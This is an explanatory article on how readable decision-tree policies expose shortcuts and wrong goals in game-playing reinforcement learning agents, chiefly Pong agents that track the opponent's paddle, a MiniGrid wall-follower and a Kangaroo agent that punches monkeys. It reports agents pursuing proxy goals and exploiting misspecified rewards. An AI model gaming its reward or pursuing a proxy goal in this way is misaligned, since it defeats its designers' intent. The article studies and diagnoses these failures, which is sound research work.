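# What interpretable policies reveal about shortcuts and wrong goals in game-playing agents

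## Shortcuts, wrong goals and readable policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward. Much of the research uses video games, especially Atari 2600 games, and the best agents passed human scores on them years ago. Most of these agents are neural networks, whose decision rules people can't read directly. An agent can therefore score well for reasons its designers would reject, and they can't tell this from the score. Researchers have found several such faults by converting the agent's decision rule into a form people can read, such as a small decision tree.

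### What a score measures

Pong illustrates the basic terms. Two paddles slide up and down at opposite edges of the screen and hit a ball back and forth. The agent moves one paddle, and the game's program moves the other. At each step the agent receives a *state*, a description of the current situation, and chooses an *action* (up, down or stay). It receives a *reward* of 1 when it wins a point and −1 when it loses one. The total reward over an episode is the *return*, which in Pong lies between −21 and 21. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts it to raise the return. A *deep agent*, whose policy is a neural network, usually receives as its state the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and without colour.

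The return measures how often each side missed the ball, not which part of the screen led the agent to move. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difficulty with a toy problem, in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the positions changed. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by position. No number of tests with the same layout can distinguish these rules.

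Here, shape is the *intended cue*, the feature the designers want the learner to use, and position is a *proxy cue*, a feature that coincides with it during training. *When Listening Becomes Easier*, a 2026 paper on robots that follow verbal instructions, formalizes this contrast. An intended policy, π(A | U, T), chooses its action A from the instruction T and the relevant parts of the scene U. A shortcut policy, π(A | U, Z), replaces the instruction with an irrelevant visual cue Z. If training always pairs instruction 1 with cue 1 and instruction 2 with cue 2, both policies behave alike. To see which one the robot learned, the experimenter has to pair each instruction with the other's cue.

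*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) bounds how much return an agent can lose by pursuing a proxy goal instead of the intended one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only a fraction α of training situations separate the two goals. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those situations and nothing in the rest, so its average return is within α of the best possible. Real training stops within some margin ε of the optimum, so whenever α ≤ ε, the agent with the wrong goal counts as fully trained. In Pong, α is close to zero for at least one proxy, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down. Agents have learned to steer by that paddle.

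The bound establishes only a possibility. The rule an agent learns depends on the biases of its network and training method. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn a proxy when it uses simpler features or is rewarded more often than the real goal. This seems to be common in Atari games. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, still report that high scores there often result from shortcuts.

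### Four faults that look alike

An agent can fail in a new situation for several reasons, and an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) helps distinguish them. The agent moves through a simulated landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. It receives a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it.

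- A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a proxy cue and fails when the proxy and intended cues come apart. The rule here is "go where the partner goes".
- *Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. When the researchers put in an "anti-expert" that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still found its way round the obstacles and followed it, although its own inputs included the mounting negative reward.
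- *Loss of competence* is plainer: the agent stops doing anything sensible. With its view flipped upside down, the same agent got stuck near the top of the map.
- *Reward misspecification* means that the reward itself favours behaviour the designers did not want. The sphere task did not have this fault. Had the designers paid the agent for staying near its partner, following the anti-expert would have earned full reward, and the mistake would have been theirs.

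The terms "shortcut", "goal misgeneralization" and "loss of competence" overlap. The first describes how a policy decides, while the other two describe what happens when cues that used to coincide no longer do. One shortcut can lead to either outcome. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the difference as one between shortcut reward functions and shortcut policies. A Pong agent that uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball is certainly using a shortcut. It also seems to have a wrong goal if its paddle stays level with the opponent's while the ball goes past, but not if its paddle wanders.

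Langosco and colleagues turn that judgement into a test. They compare how probable the agent's path τ through the new environment is under two explanations. Under the first, something optimizing a reward function produced the path, and the probability p_agt(τ) is averaged over candidate reward functions. Under the second, a fixed mechanism with no aim produced it, with probability p_dev(τ). If the reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be able to carry out the intended task in the new setting, which they would check by seeing whether a little further tuning brings out that ability. Both definitions are about behaviour and don't require a desire or a stored goal inside the network.

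The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. An agent that plans with a model of its world will make fewer mistakes if the model improves, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the agent has a wrong goal, the same improvement helps it pursue that goal more effectively. Competence can also make the outcome worse. The sphere agent lost a great deal of reward by following the anti-expert, but would have lost none by standing still. Misspecified rewards need yet another remedy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent must cross a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward model also rewarded getting close to the key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. More varied levels would not obviously help,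 since the model would still reward staying on the ladder.

Papers on game agents often call all of these failures "misalignment". *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) treats goal misgeneralization as the name for shortcut learning in deep reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) defines misaligned policies as policies that rely on shortcuts. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) is more careful in its examples, using "goal misalignment" for Pong and "ill-defined reward" for Kangaroo, a game in which punching monkeys earns more reward than reaching the joey. Readers can learn little about a failure from the word "misalignment" alone. They also need to know whether the reward was right and whether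 the agent was still competent when it failed.

### How to read a decision tree policy

An *interpretable policy* is a policy that a person can read, such as a set of logic rules, a short program or, most often in this literature, a decision tree. Each branching point of a tree compares one quantity with a cutoff to choose the next branch, and each leaf holds an action. A tree over raw pixels would be useless to a reader, because each comparison would concern the brightness of one pixel. Designers therefore build an *object-centric agent*, which receives a list of objects and their properties instead of pixels, and define *concepts*, which are named quantities such as the vertical distance between two objects. The full set of concepts is the *concept vocabulary*. If every decision can depend only on these concepts, the design is a *concept bottleneck*.

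Here is an invented tree of depth two for Pong, with the agent on the right-hand side:

```
horizontal speed of ball > 0 ?   (ball is approaching)
├── no:  STAY
└── yes: height of ball − height of own paddle > 0 ?
         ├── yes: UP
         └── no:  DOWN
```

One path through the tree moves the agent's paddle up when the ball is approaching and is higher than the paddle. A reader can also see that no leaf under "approaching" lets the paddle stay still, so it will tremble around the height of the ball. If the lower comparison used the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, the tree would keep its shape and would probably score about as well in the ordinary game, but a reader could see the fault in one line.

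The lower comparison works only because the designers supplied the difference between two heights as a concept. This kind of tree tests one quantity at a time, so given only the two heights, it could only approximate the comparison by using many cutoffs. A neural network can learn such relations itself. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relational concepts from their agents in nine Atari games, the trees got worse in six games and the networks got worse in only one.

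Each path through a decision tree shows the conditions that lead to an action. In one Skiing state, the agent steers right because the left flag of the gate is more than 15 pixels from the skier horizontally, which is a sensible reason. But that path explains the agent's action only in states that reach the same leaf, and a tree with hundreds of leaves has hundreds of paths.

### Distilling a network or learning the policy directly

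*Distillation* trains a readable policy to imitate a neural one. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced the standard method, VIPER, which produces a decision tree. In each round, the current tree plays the game, and the neural network labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would have chosen. VIPER adds these examples to those from earlier rounds and draws a training set from all of them, favouring states where the worst action would lead to a much worse result than the best one. It then fits a new tree to that set. After the last round, it keeps the best tree.

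In Pong this gave a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect return of 21, where an older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes. Even 769 nodes is a lot to read, and Bastani and colleagues cared more about whether software could verify the tree than whether people could understand it. The inputs they list describe the ball and the agent's own paddle but not the opponent's paddle, so the tree could not contain a rule about the opponent's paddle even if the network used it.

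Distillation also loses performance when a tree is a poor fit for what the network does. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. On the easy pole-balancing task, the tree scored 488 against the network's 500. On two simulated walking and running tasks, it scored roughly half as much as the network (1,815 against 3,917, and 5,023 against 8,898). They could then prune many of the trees heavily, and they cut the pole-balancing tree to six leaves with no loss in performance. But they used the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability and did not test readability on people.

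The other route is to learn the readable policy directly from reward. Trees are hard to train this way because the usual methods need a gradient, and a hard yes-or-no split doesn't provide a useful one. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, which keeps the hard splits when the agent acts and substitutes a smooth curve when it computes the gradient. One SYMPOL tree drives an underpowered car out of a valley with a simple main rule, which is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already rolling so that it swings higher each time.

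In a pendulum swing-up task, where scores are negative and zero is best, SYMPOL's trees averaged −323, compared with −1,251 for depth-five trees distilled from a network and −191 for the network itself. The gap between SYMPOL and the network was much larger in a moon-landing task, where the network scored 241 and SYMPOL scored −57, still ahead of the small distilled trees. Ringer and Tokic's far bigger distilled tree reached 233 on a version of that task, so making a tree larger seems to recover much of the performance but makes the tree harder to read.

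The two routes also support different conclusions. A directly learned tree is the policy that acts, so a flaw in the tree is a flaw in the agent, but a network trained on the same game may not share it. A distilled tree is evidence about the network it imitates, but only to the extent of its *fidelity*, or how closely it matches that network. Equal returns don't guarantee high fidelity, because two policies can earn them by different rules. Delfosse and colleagues combine the two routes in their bottleneck agents by training a small network on named concepts and then using VIPER to turn it into a tree.

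For a deep agent, then, a suspicious rule in a tree is a hypothesis to test. Researchers have searched policies in Pong and several other games for irrelevant cues, then tested their suspicions by changing one known aspect of the game. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) prefer changes that don't reduce human players' performance, since an agent may do worse on a harder game only because it is harder. Delfosse and colleagues caution in *JAXtari* that some changes alter the objective or the best policy, which makes the comparison ambiguous. Other experimenters plant a shortcut during training so that they know the right diagnosis beforehand, as in CoinRun, a platform game where the coin was always at the end of the level. Repairs also provide evidence, because if an agent recovers once it can no longer use a concept, that concept probably caused the failure. Work on explaining the networks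 themselves, through maps of influential pixels or distilled trees, is relevant to whether any of this applies to deep agents. Studies with human readers measure how often people given an explanation identify the flawed agent.

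## The Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle

The best-known shortcut found by reading a policy is in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues trained an object-centric agent, turned its policy into a decision tree, and found that it chose its moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles. It seemed to make little use of the ball. This wasn't apparent from its scores, since it was beating the built-in opponent by about 17 points a game.

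### From the screen to an action

They call their agents SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A SCoBot splits the policy into three functions, and a person can inspect what passes from one to the next:

```
s  ── ω ──>  Ω  ── μ ──>  Γ  ── ρ ──>  a
frames       objects      relations    action
```

The policy is π = ρ ∘ μ ∘ ω. The agent applies ω to the recent frames, μ to the resulting objects and ρ to the resulting relations.

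The *object extractor* ω returns a list of objects with their properties, such as category, colour, and current and previous position. A detector trained on labelled images could do this, but Delfosse and colleagues used OCAtari to save computing time. OCAtari reads the object data that the game stores in the emulated console's memory, so the positions are almost exact.

The *relation extractor* μ applies a fixed list of functions, written by the designers rather than learned, to single objects and pairs of objects. The functions include distance along each axis, speed, velocity, and a projection of one object onto another's path. In Pong, the output includes the vertical distance from the agent's paddle to the ball and to the opponent's paddle. The agent therefore had the concept a good player needs, distance to the ball, from the start, so a missing concept can't explain why it followed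 the opponent's paddle.

Reinforcement learning trains only the *action selector* ρ. It begins as a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, that takes the relations as input and chooses an action. Delfosse and colleagues trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that makes small updates to raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. They then used VIPER to distil the network into a decision tree.

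They trained each kind of agent three times, from different random seeds, for 20 million frames. They then played the best checkpoint from each run for 20 games. The SCoBots averaged 17.2 points, and deep agents trained on pixels with the same method averaged 16.4. Random play scores −20.7. Both kinds of agent beat the human reference score of 14.6, so by the usual standard they had mastered the game.

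### What the tree compared

For one Pong state, Delfosse and colleagues print the path that the agent's decision took through the tree. The path depends on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and they read it as a sign that the agent was "largely ignoring the ball's position". One path is weak evidence for that, because other leaves of the same tree may well use the ball. But it gave them a specific question to investigate, which was why anyone could play Pong well by watching the opponent's paddle.

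In their 2025 study of simplified Atari games, Blüml and colleagues write that the opponent is programmed to move up if the ball is above its paddle and down if the ball is below, so it follows the ball with a small delay. An agent that keeps level with the opponent therefore tracks the ball indirectly, much as the sphere-visiting agent got the correct order from the expert bot.

To measure how closely the two heights agree, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. They computed three correlation coefficients:

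- Pearson's coefficient, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was 99.6%.
- Spearman's coefficient does the same for ranks, and was 99.5%.
- Kendall's coefficient compares every moment with every other moment, and was 96.4%. Leaving ties aside, this means that in about 98% of comparisons, the moment with the higher ball was also the moment with the higher paddle.

The court is about 156 pixels high. If the ball's height were spread evenly over that range, a Pearson correlation of 99.6% would mean that a straight-line estimate of the ball's height from the opponent's paddle is typically off by roughly 4 pixels. The agent can tolerate a larger error than that, because its own paddle is 16 pixels tall and still meets the ball when its centre is up to 8 pixels off.

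These correlations come from a random agent's games. They are probably lower in a trained agent's games, because a good player scores by sending the ball where the opponent's paddle can't reach it. I don't expect this to weaken the shortcut much, though, because the ball and the opponent's paddle separate while the ball is travelling away from the agent, when the agent has nothing to catch.

The opponent's paddle is most accurate as a proxy for the ball's height when the ball is coming towards the agent, which is when the agent needs the cue. The opponent has just hit the ball, so its paddle was level with the ball a moment earlier and keeps following it.

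Reaching the ball isn't enough to win because, according to Delfosse and colleagues, the opponent easily returns a ball that comes off the middle of the paddle. To score, the agent has to hit the ball with the outermost 3 pixels at either end, which sends it off at a steep angle. They estimate that a randomly placed paddle makes a winning shot about 3% of the time. A tree that compares the positions of the two paddles could also make these shots by using a cutoff a few pixels away from zero. The agent's paddle would then settle slightly above or below the opponent's, and the ball would hit the end of the agent's paddle.

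### Where the two rules part

An invented example shows when the shortcut matters. Positions are in pixels from the top of the screen, so larger numbers are lower down, and the court runs from about 34 to 190. The agent moves the centre of its paddle towards the height of the ball under the *ball rule*, and towards the centre of the opponent's paddle under the *paddle rule*.

The opponent hit the ball at 60. The ball is now at 110, moving down, and will reach the agent's side at 150.

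| Situation | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Own paddle | Ball rule | Paddle rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 110 | 106 | 80 | down | down |
| Opponent stands still after its shot | 110 | 60 | 80 | down | up |

In the ordinary game, the opponent's paddle trails the ball by 4 pixels. The two rules give different moves only while the agent's paddle is between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, and by then it covers both. For example, when the ball arrives at height 150, the paddle rule has brought the agent's paddle to about 146, where it covers 138 to 154 and returns the ball.

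If the opponent stands still, the paddle rule moves the agent's paddle up to 60 and keeps it there, and the ball passes more than 80 pixels below it. The ball's flight hasn't changed, so an agent using the ball rule would return it as usual.

### Hiding the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues tested their interpretation on two game variants, without retraining the agents. In *NoEnemy* the opponent is invisible but keeps playing, so the ball behaves as before and only the agent's input changes.

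In the ordinary game, the SCoBots averaged about 107 and the deep agents about 105, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference player scores 100. In NoEnemy, both fell to the level of random play, losing almost every point. Deep agents trained with another method, DQN (deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action), failed in a similar way. One of them beat the opponent easily in the ordinary game but couldn't return the ball once the opponent was hidden.

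The deep agents' failure is the more interesting result because nobody had a readable version of their policies. A tree from one agent had suggested a weakness, and separately trained agents that learned from pixels failed the same test. Maps of the pixels that influenced those networks had looked reassuring because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

But an agent could fail in NoEnemy for more than one reason. Ordinary Pong always includes the opponent's paddle, so hiding it also gives the agent input unlike any it saw in training. The network might fail because it had been using the paddle to locate the ball, or because the paddle's absence disrupts its calculations in some less specific way.

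The ambiguity is worse for a SCoBot, because the distance between the paddles still needs a value when there is only one paddle. Suppose the software recorded the missing paddle's height as 0, which is above the top of the court. The paddle rule would then drive the agent's own paddle to the top and hold it there. A more sensible tree that tested this distance only once, near the root, and used the ball everywhere else could also fail, because the wrong value could send every state down the wrong branch. So the collapse is good evidence that the opponent's paddle affects the decision, but weak evidence about what the agent uses it for.

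Delfosse and colleagues retrained SCoBots with the opponent pruned from the object list, and these agents could play both versions. This shows that NoEnemy is winnable without seeing the opponent. It can't show how the original agents dealt with a missing paddle, because the two versions look identical to an agent that never receives the opponent's position.

### Freezing the opponent

The other variant, *LazyEnemy*, keeps both paddles in view. The opponent returns the ball normally and then stands still until the agent has hit it back, as in the second row of the example. Blüml and colleagues, some of whom were on the earlier team, tested a wider range of agents on this variant. Most had trained for 200 million frames, ten times as long as the original SCoBots. Each agent's score below is the average of the middle half of its results. For people, the researchers averaged the middle half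 of each player's games and then took the mean across players.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN (a variant of DQN) | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN (a variant of DQN) | 19 | −18 |
| C51 (a variant of DQN) | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 |
| PPO with binary masks | 19 | 12 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

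A return of 19 corresponds to winning 21–2, and a return of −15 to losing 21–6. A player loses a point in Pong only by missing the ball, so the DQN and PPO agents must have begun to miss balls that they used to reach. This rules out the explanation that they watched the opponent only to aim the ball away from it. In that case, a change in the opponent's behaviour could have spoiled their aim and made them win fewer points, but it would not have made them lose more.

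LazyEnemy also answers the simple version of the missing-input objection, since the opponent's paddle is on the screen and looks normal. A subtler version remains, because in training the agents would rarely have seen a ball approaching them while the opponent's paddle was far from the ball's height. The combination is new even though each part is familiar. Any experiment that separates two cues that always coincided in training must show the agent a combination it hasn't seen. Still, the opponent's position would not affect an agent that located the ball only by looking at the ball. LazyEnemy is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that, for the agents that collapsed, the ability to reach the ball depends on the opponent's position.

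This doesn't show exactly which rule the networks follow. They might follow the opponent's paddle alone, average the two cues, or fail whenever the cues disagree. The agents still won about six points a game, more than random play, but that is consistent with several of these possibilities. For instance, an agent that followed only the paddle would still return any ball that arrived at roughly the height where the opponent had hit it.

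Recording the position of the agent's paddle as the ball goes past would be more informative than the score. It would show whether the paddle just wanders or stays level with the motionless opponent, which would point to a wrong goal. A cleaner experiment would combine the two variants by having the real opponent play invisibly while the game draws a decoy paddle at a height the experimenters choose. If the agent moved its paddle to the decoy's height, that would be strong evidence that it follows the paddle it sees.

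LazyEnemy doesn't make the ball harder to reach, because the opponent's freeze doesn't alter the ball's path towards the agent. There is also no sign of added difficulty in the human scores, but they are weaker evidence. The players were not experts and were already losing the ordinary game by about 15 points, so they had little room to do worse. They also played the variant last, after practising on the ordinary game.

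Not every agent collapsed, which is the main reason to be careful about generalizing. IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of the game at once, and here it used a more complex network. Its score went from 9 to 6, and the confidence intervals overlap. Its modest score in the ordinary game doesn't explain the small drop, because C51 scored lower there and still fell to −13. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method is responsible, but their comparison wasn't designed to separate the effect of the method from that of the network.

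The two agents with masks also held up fairly well. They could see the opponent's paddle but lost only 6 or 7 points when it stopped moving. They used PPO, like the agent that fell to −15, but their images showed the objects as simple shapes without the background. Their shorter training, only 40 million frames, may also be part of the reason.

Blüml and colleagues write that the deep PPO agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. The scores make this the most likely interpretation for PPO and the DQN family, but they don't support the same claim about IMPALA or deep agents in general.

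Overlapping groups of researchers ran both sets of tests, so the second isn't an independent replication of the first. But Blüml and colleagues trained only the PPO agents themselves, and took the DQN, MDQN and C51 agents from a public collection by Gogianu and others. Agents from both sources collapsed, so a quirk in one group's training code is an unlikely cause.

### Why the paddle and not the ball

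Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball because the ball flickers, which might make the paddle a more reliable cue to the ball's position.

This explanation fits the SCoBots poorly. They received positions from the console's memory, so flicker on the screen should make little difference unless OCAtari also drops the ball from its list whenever the game doesn't draw it. Moderately unreliable positions don't seem to hurt much either. In a separate test, Delfosse and colleagues made the extractor miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. Network agents that used the resulting noisy relations learned about as well as without the noise in every game except Kangaroo. That result is limited evidence here, because a good score in Pong doesn't show which cue the agent was using.

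Flicker is a more plausible explanation for the deep agents, which do learn from the screen. The ball is also much smaller than a paddle, especially after the image is shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, so the paddle may be easier for a network to detect even when the ball is visible. The results for the mask agents are compatible with this, because their input shows the ball as a clear shape and they depended less on the opponent.

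Since the reward hardly favours either rule, a small advantage or the network's random starting values could decide which one the agent learns. Experimenters could test the flicker explanation by training agents with many seeds on a version of Pong that draws the ball steadily, then testing them on LazyEnemy. If flicker is the cause, most of those agents should keep their scores.

### Earlier signs of overfitting to the opponent

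Delfosse and colleagues describe the shortcut as previously unknown, which seems fair for the specific cue. But researchers already suspected that Pong agents learn their opponent's behaviour more than the game itself. In *Does DQN really learn?*, He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) observed that after a few million training steps, a standard DQN agent perfects a "kill shot" to the upper or lower part of the court that the built-in opponent can't return. They also cited earlier work by Witty and others for the claim that a small change in an opponent's behaviour can completely disrupt such an agent's play.

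Their remedy was self-play, in which an agent trains against earlier versions of itself. In one scheme, called Pool, the opponent is a random choice from the five most recent saved versions. In the other, called Chainer, each new agent trains against its predecessor until it wins by more than 15 points on average, then becomes the next agent's opponent. The chain starts from a standard DQN agent trained for 45 million steps.

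The self-play agents beat that DQN agent easily. A Pool agent with half a million steps of training won by 18.2 points on average, and the seventh agent in the chain won by 20. He et al. also trained new opponents specifically to defeat the standard agent, which were winning 21–0 within about a million steps.

In hindsight, this is what one would expect if the DQN agent had been following the opponent's paddle, which tracks the ball. A barely trained network moves its paddle differently from the built-in opponent, so the agent would have lost that cue. But the same results have other possible explanations. The first agent in the chain trained directly against the DQN agent and could have learned its weaknesses, and all of these opponents may have played shots that the built-in one never plays. The experiment changed both the opponent's shots and its movements, whereas LazyEnemy changes only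 how the opponent moves between shots.

He and colleagues also fitted a linear model to predict where the ball would reach the agent's side from the activity of a network's last layer. The model explained 41% of the variation in the landing point for the standard agent, compared with 55% for Pool and 57% for Chainer. The gap is modest in pixels, since the typical error was about 17 for the standard agent and 14 for Chainer on a court 82 pixels high. The standard agent's network seems to have held less information about the ball in a form that a linear model could use.

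That is consistent with the shortcut, but it doesn't identify the opponent's paddle as the cue. A network that represents the landing point poorly could still follow the ball's current height, which is enough to play by the ball rule. He and his colleagues had good evidence that the standard agent depended on its opponent, and the feature they could name was the kill shot. The comparison in the SCoBot's tree pointed to a different dependence, on the opponent's paddle position while the ball approaches, and that was specific enough to test.

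## Faults found by reading policies in other games

Researchers have reported at least two more faults alongside a readable policy. One agent, in a small grid world, follows the wall instead of looking for its goal. Another, in the Atari game Kangaroo, fights monkeys instead of climbing to the joey. Neither discovery is as impressive as the one in Pong, because the grid world's designers built it to expose this kind of fault, and anyone watching the Kangaroo agent could have noticed that it wasn't climbing.

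### The wall-follower in DistShift

DistShift is a task in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent starts in the top-left corner of a walled room and has to reach a green goal square in the top-right corner without stepping into lava. It can turn left, turn right or move one square forward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift* page, the task is meant to test generalization and has two slightly different variants, so that researchers can train an agent on one and test it on the other. Within a variant, the goal and the lava never move. The agent is supposed to look for the green square, but any rule that takes it to the top-right corner also earns a reward. A longer route reduces that reward only slightly.

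Marton and colleagues trained a decision tree on this task with SYMPOL. The agent saw a three-by-three grid of squares, made up of its own row and the two rows ahead. Each concept is a yes-or-no fact about one square, such as whether the square directly ahead holds lava.

SYMPOL learns the tree directly from reward. Each split in the tree stores a score and a cutoff for every concept, and when the agent acts, the split tests only the concept with the highest score. If that concept has value *s* and cutoff *τ*, the split computes

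round(σ(*s* − *τ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The result, which decides the branch, is 1 if *s* is above the cutoff and 0 if it is below. For example, if the square ahead holds lava (*s* = 1) and the cutoff is 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, which rounds to 1. When SYMPOL computes the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of σ, which is about 0.235 here. It treats the choice of concept in a similar way, so training can also change which concept a split tests.

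During training, PPO uses a neural network's estimates of future reward to evaluate each action. But only the tree selects actions, so it describes the agent's behaviour even in states that the agent never met in training.

A distilled tree, by contrast, may not behave like the network it imitates. Marton and colleagues also distilled networks into trees, using 25 recorded runs per network. On DistShift, the distilled trees scored no worse than SYMPOL, averaging 0.952 and 0.954 against its 0.939. But the layout never changes, so 25 runs by a competent network pass through nearly the same few states. A tree fitted to those runs can match the network in those states and still be a poor guide to what the network would do outside the training route, which is what matters for goal misgeneralization.

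#### What the tree contained

Marton and colleagues summarize the SYMPOL tree as two rules. The agent keeps an empty square on its left, which in this room makes it follow the wall, and it doesn't step into lava. It has no rule for getting around lava, and neither rule involves the goal.

The returns are consistent with this reading. MiniGrid's reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), and DistShift allows 252 steps. A return of 0.954 means 13 steps, the length of the shortest safe route, counting turns. SYMPOL's 0.939 means 17 steps, exactly the number needed to walk down the left wall, along the bottom and up the right wall to the goal, with the wall always on the agent's right and open floor on its left. Judged by its score alone, the agent would seem only slightly inefficient.

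To test the reading, Marton and colleagues put the goal and the lava at random positions. They show two runs of the original agent:

- In one, it followed the wall until it came to lava and got stuck there.
- In the other, the goal was directly to the left of its route. The agent walked past it and got stuck at lava further on.

The second run is stronger evidence, because the agent didn't respond to a goal that was next to it and in its field of view. But two runs are too few to tell how often the agent fails, and no success rate is reported. A wall-follower should still succeed whenever the goal lies on its route with no lava in the way. Marton and colleagues add that policies people can't read behaved the same way, but they give no figures for this either.

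The agent certainly used a shortcut, with the wall as the proxy cue, but their stronger label, goal misgeneralization, is doubtful. Shah and colleagues require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new situation. This agent could not turn towards a goal beside it or get around lava, and it followed the wall competently only until lava blocked the way. An agent that passed the goal and kept circling the room would be a better example of goal misgeneralization.

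Reading the policy also added less here than it did in Pong. In DistShift's standard second variant, a strip of lava lies along the bottom wall, directly across the 17-step route. Running the agent in that variant would probably have exposed the fault without anyone reading the tree. Reading the tree did make it possible to explain the fault before the test and to predict that moving either the goal or the lava would cause trouble.

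#### The retrained tree

Marton and colleagues then retrained the agent with the goal and lava at random positions. They published the new tree as code, which is equivalent to this diagram:

```
goal one square to the left ?
├── yes: TURN LEFT
└── no:  goal one square to the right ?
         ├── yes: TURN RIGHT
         └── no:  wall two squares ahead ?
                  ├── yes: goal diagonally ahead, on the right ?
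                  │        ├── yes: lava one square to the right ?
                  │        │        ├── yes: TURN LEFT
                  │        │        └── no:  FORWARD
                  │        └── no:  goal one square ahead ?
                  │                 ├── yes: FORWARD
                  │                 └── no:  TURN LEFT
                  └── no:  lava one square ahead ?
                           ├── yes: TURN RIGHT
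                           └── no:  FORWARD
```

The first two splits turn the agent towards a goal beside it, which the old agent failed to do. If there is no goal on either side, the next split checks for a wall two squares ahead. If there is no wall there, the agent walks forward, or turns right if lava is in the way. If there is a wall, the agent turns left unless the goal is straight ahead or diagonally ahead on the right.

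Together, these rules make the agent search a room without lava by walking anticlockwise in a loop, one square in from the wall, until the goal is beside it. The floor in DistShift is only seven squares by five, so every square is either on this loop or next to it. The diagonal test handles the corners, where the agent goes one step further than usual, finds the goal on its right and turns.

The new agent reached the goal in both layouts where the old one had failed. Marton and colleagues conclude that it has learned to avoid lava and walls and to recognize the goal. Their conclusion is fair for rooms of this size, but the tree has two weaknesses they don't discuss.

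One weakness is that the search pattern depends on the size of the room. In a much larger room without lava, the agent would circle near the walls forever and never come close to a goal in the middle. The other weakness is a path that ends in FORWARD without testing the square ahead. If there is a wall two squares ahead, the goal is diagonally ahead on the right, and there is no lava to the right, the agent moves into the square ahead even if that square holds lava.

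Both are predictions that could be checked in a few test rooms. The randomized rooms may rarely or never have produced the second situation, in which case nothing in training would have corrected it. Still, a reader can find these problems in a seven-split tree in a few minutes, which wouldn't be possible with a network that had learned the same behaviour.

### Monkeys and the joey in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who starts on the bottom floor and has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. She can also punch monkeys for points.

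Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots to play Kangaroo using the game's own score as the reward, without pruning any concepts from the vocabulary. As they did for Pong, they print the path that one decision took through the tree. They use it to illustrate agents that learn to fight monkeys on the bottom floor instead of going to the joey.

A single path is again weak evidence. Better evidence comes from a separate measurement, in which neither these SCoBots nor the deep agents completed the level.

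Delfosse and colleagues attribute this to the reward, since they believe that punching monkeys yields more total reward than climbing to the joey. If they are right, the reward is misspecified, and an agent that stays on the bottom floor is doing what the reward encourages. It does so in the ordinary game, with every cue where it was in training. In DistShift, by contrast, the reward was correct, but the training layout did not separate the goal from the wall. Randomizing the layout helped there, but it wouldn't make climbing yield more reward than punching.

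#### The added reward

The repair was a bonus for progress towards the joey. Delfosse and colleagues describe it as based on the distance between mother and joey, but their code rewards progress along a fixed route. It numbers the floors from 0 at the top to 3 at the bottom. If the kangaroo moves Δ*x* pixels to the right and Δ*y* pixels down in one step, the bonus is

- Δ*x* − Δ*y*/5 on odd-numbered floors, where the route leads right
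- −Δ*x* − Δ*y*/5 on even-numbered floors, where it leads left.

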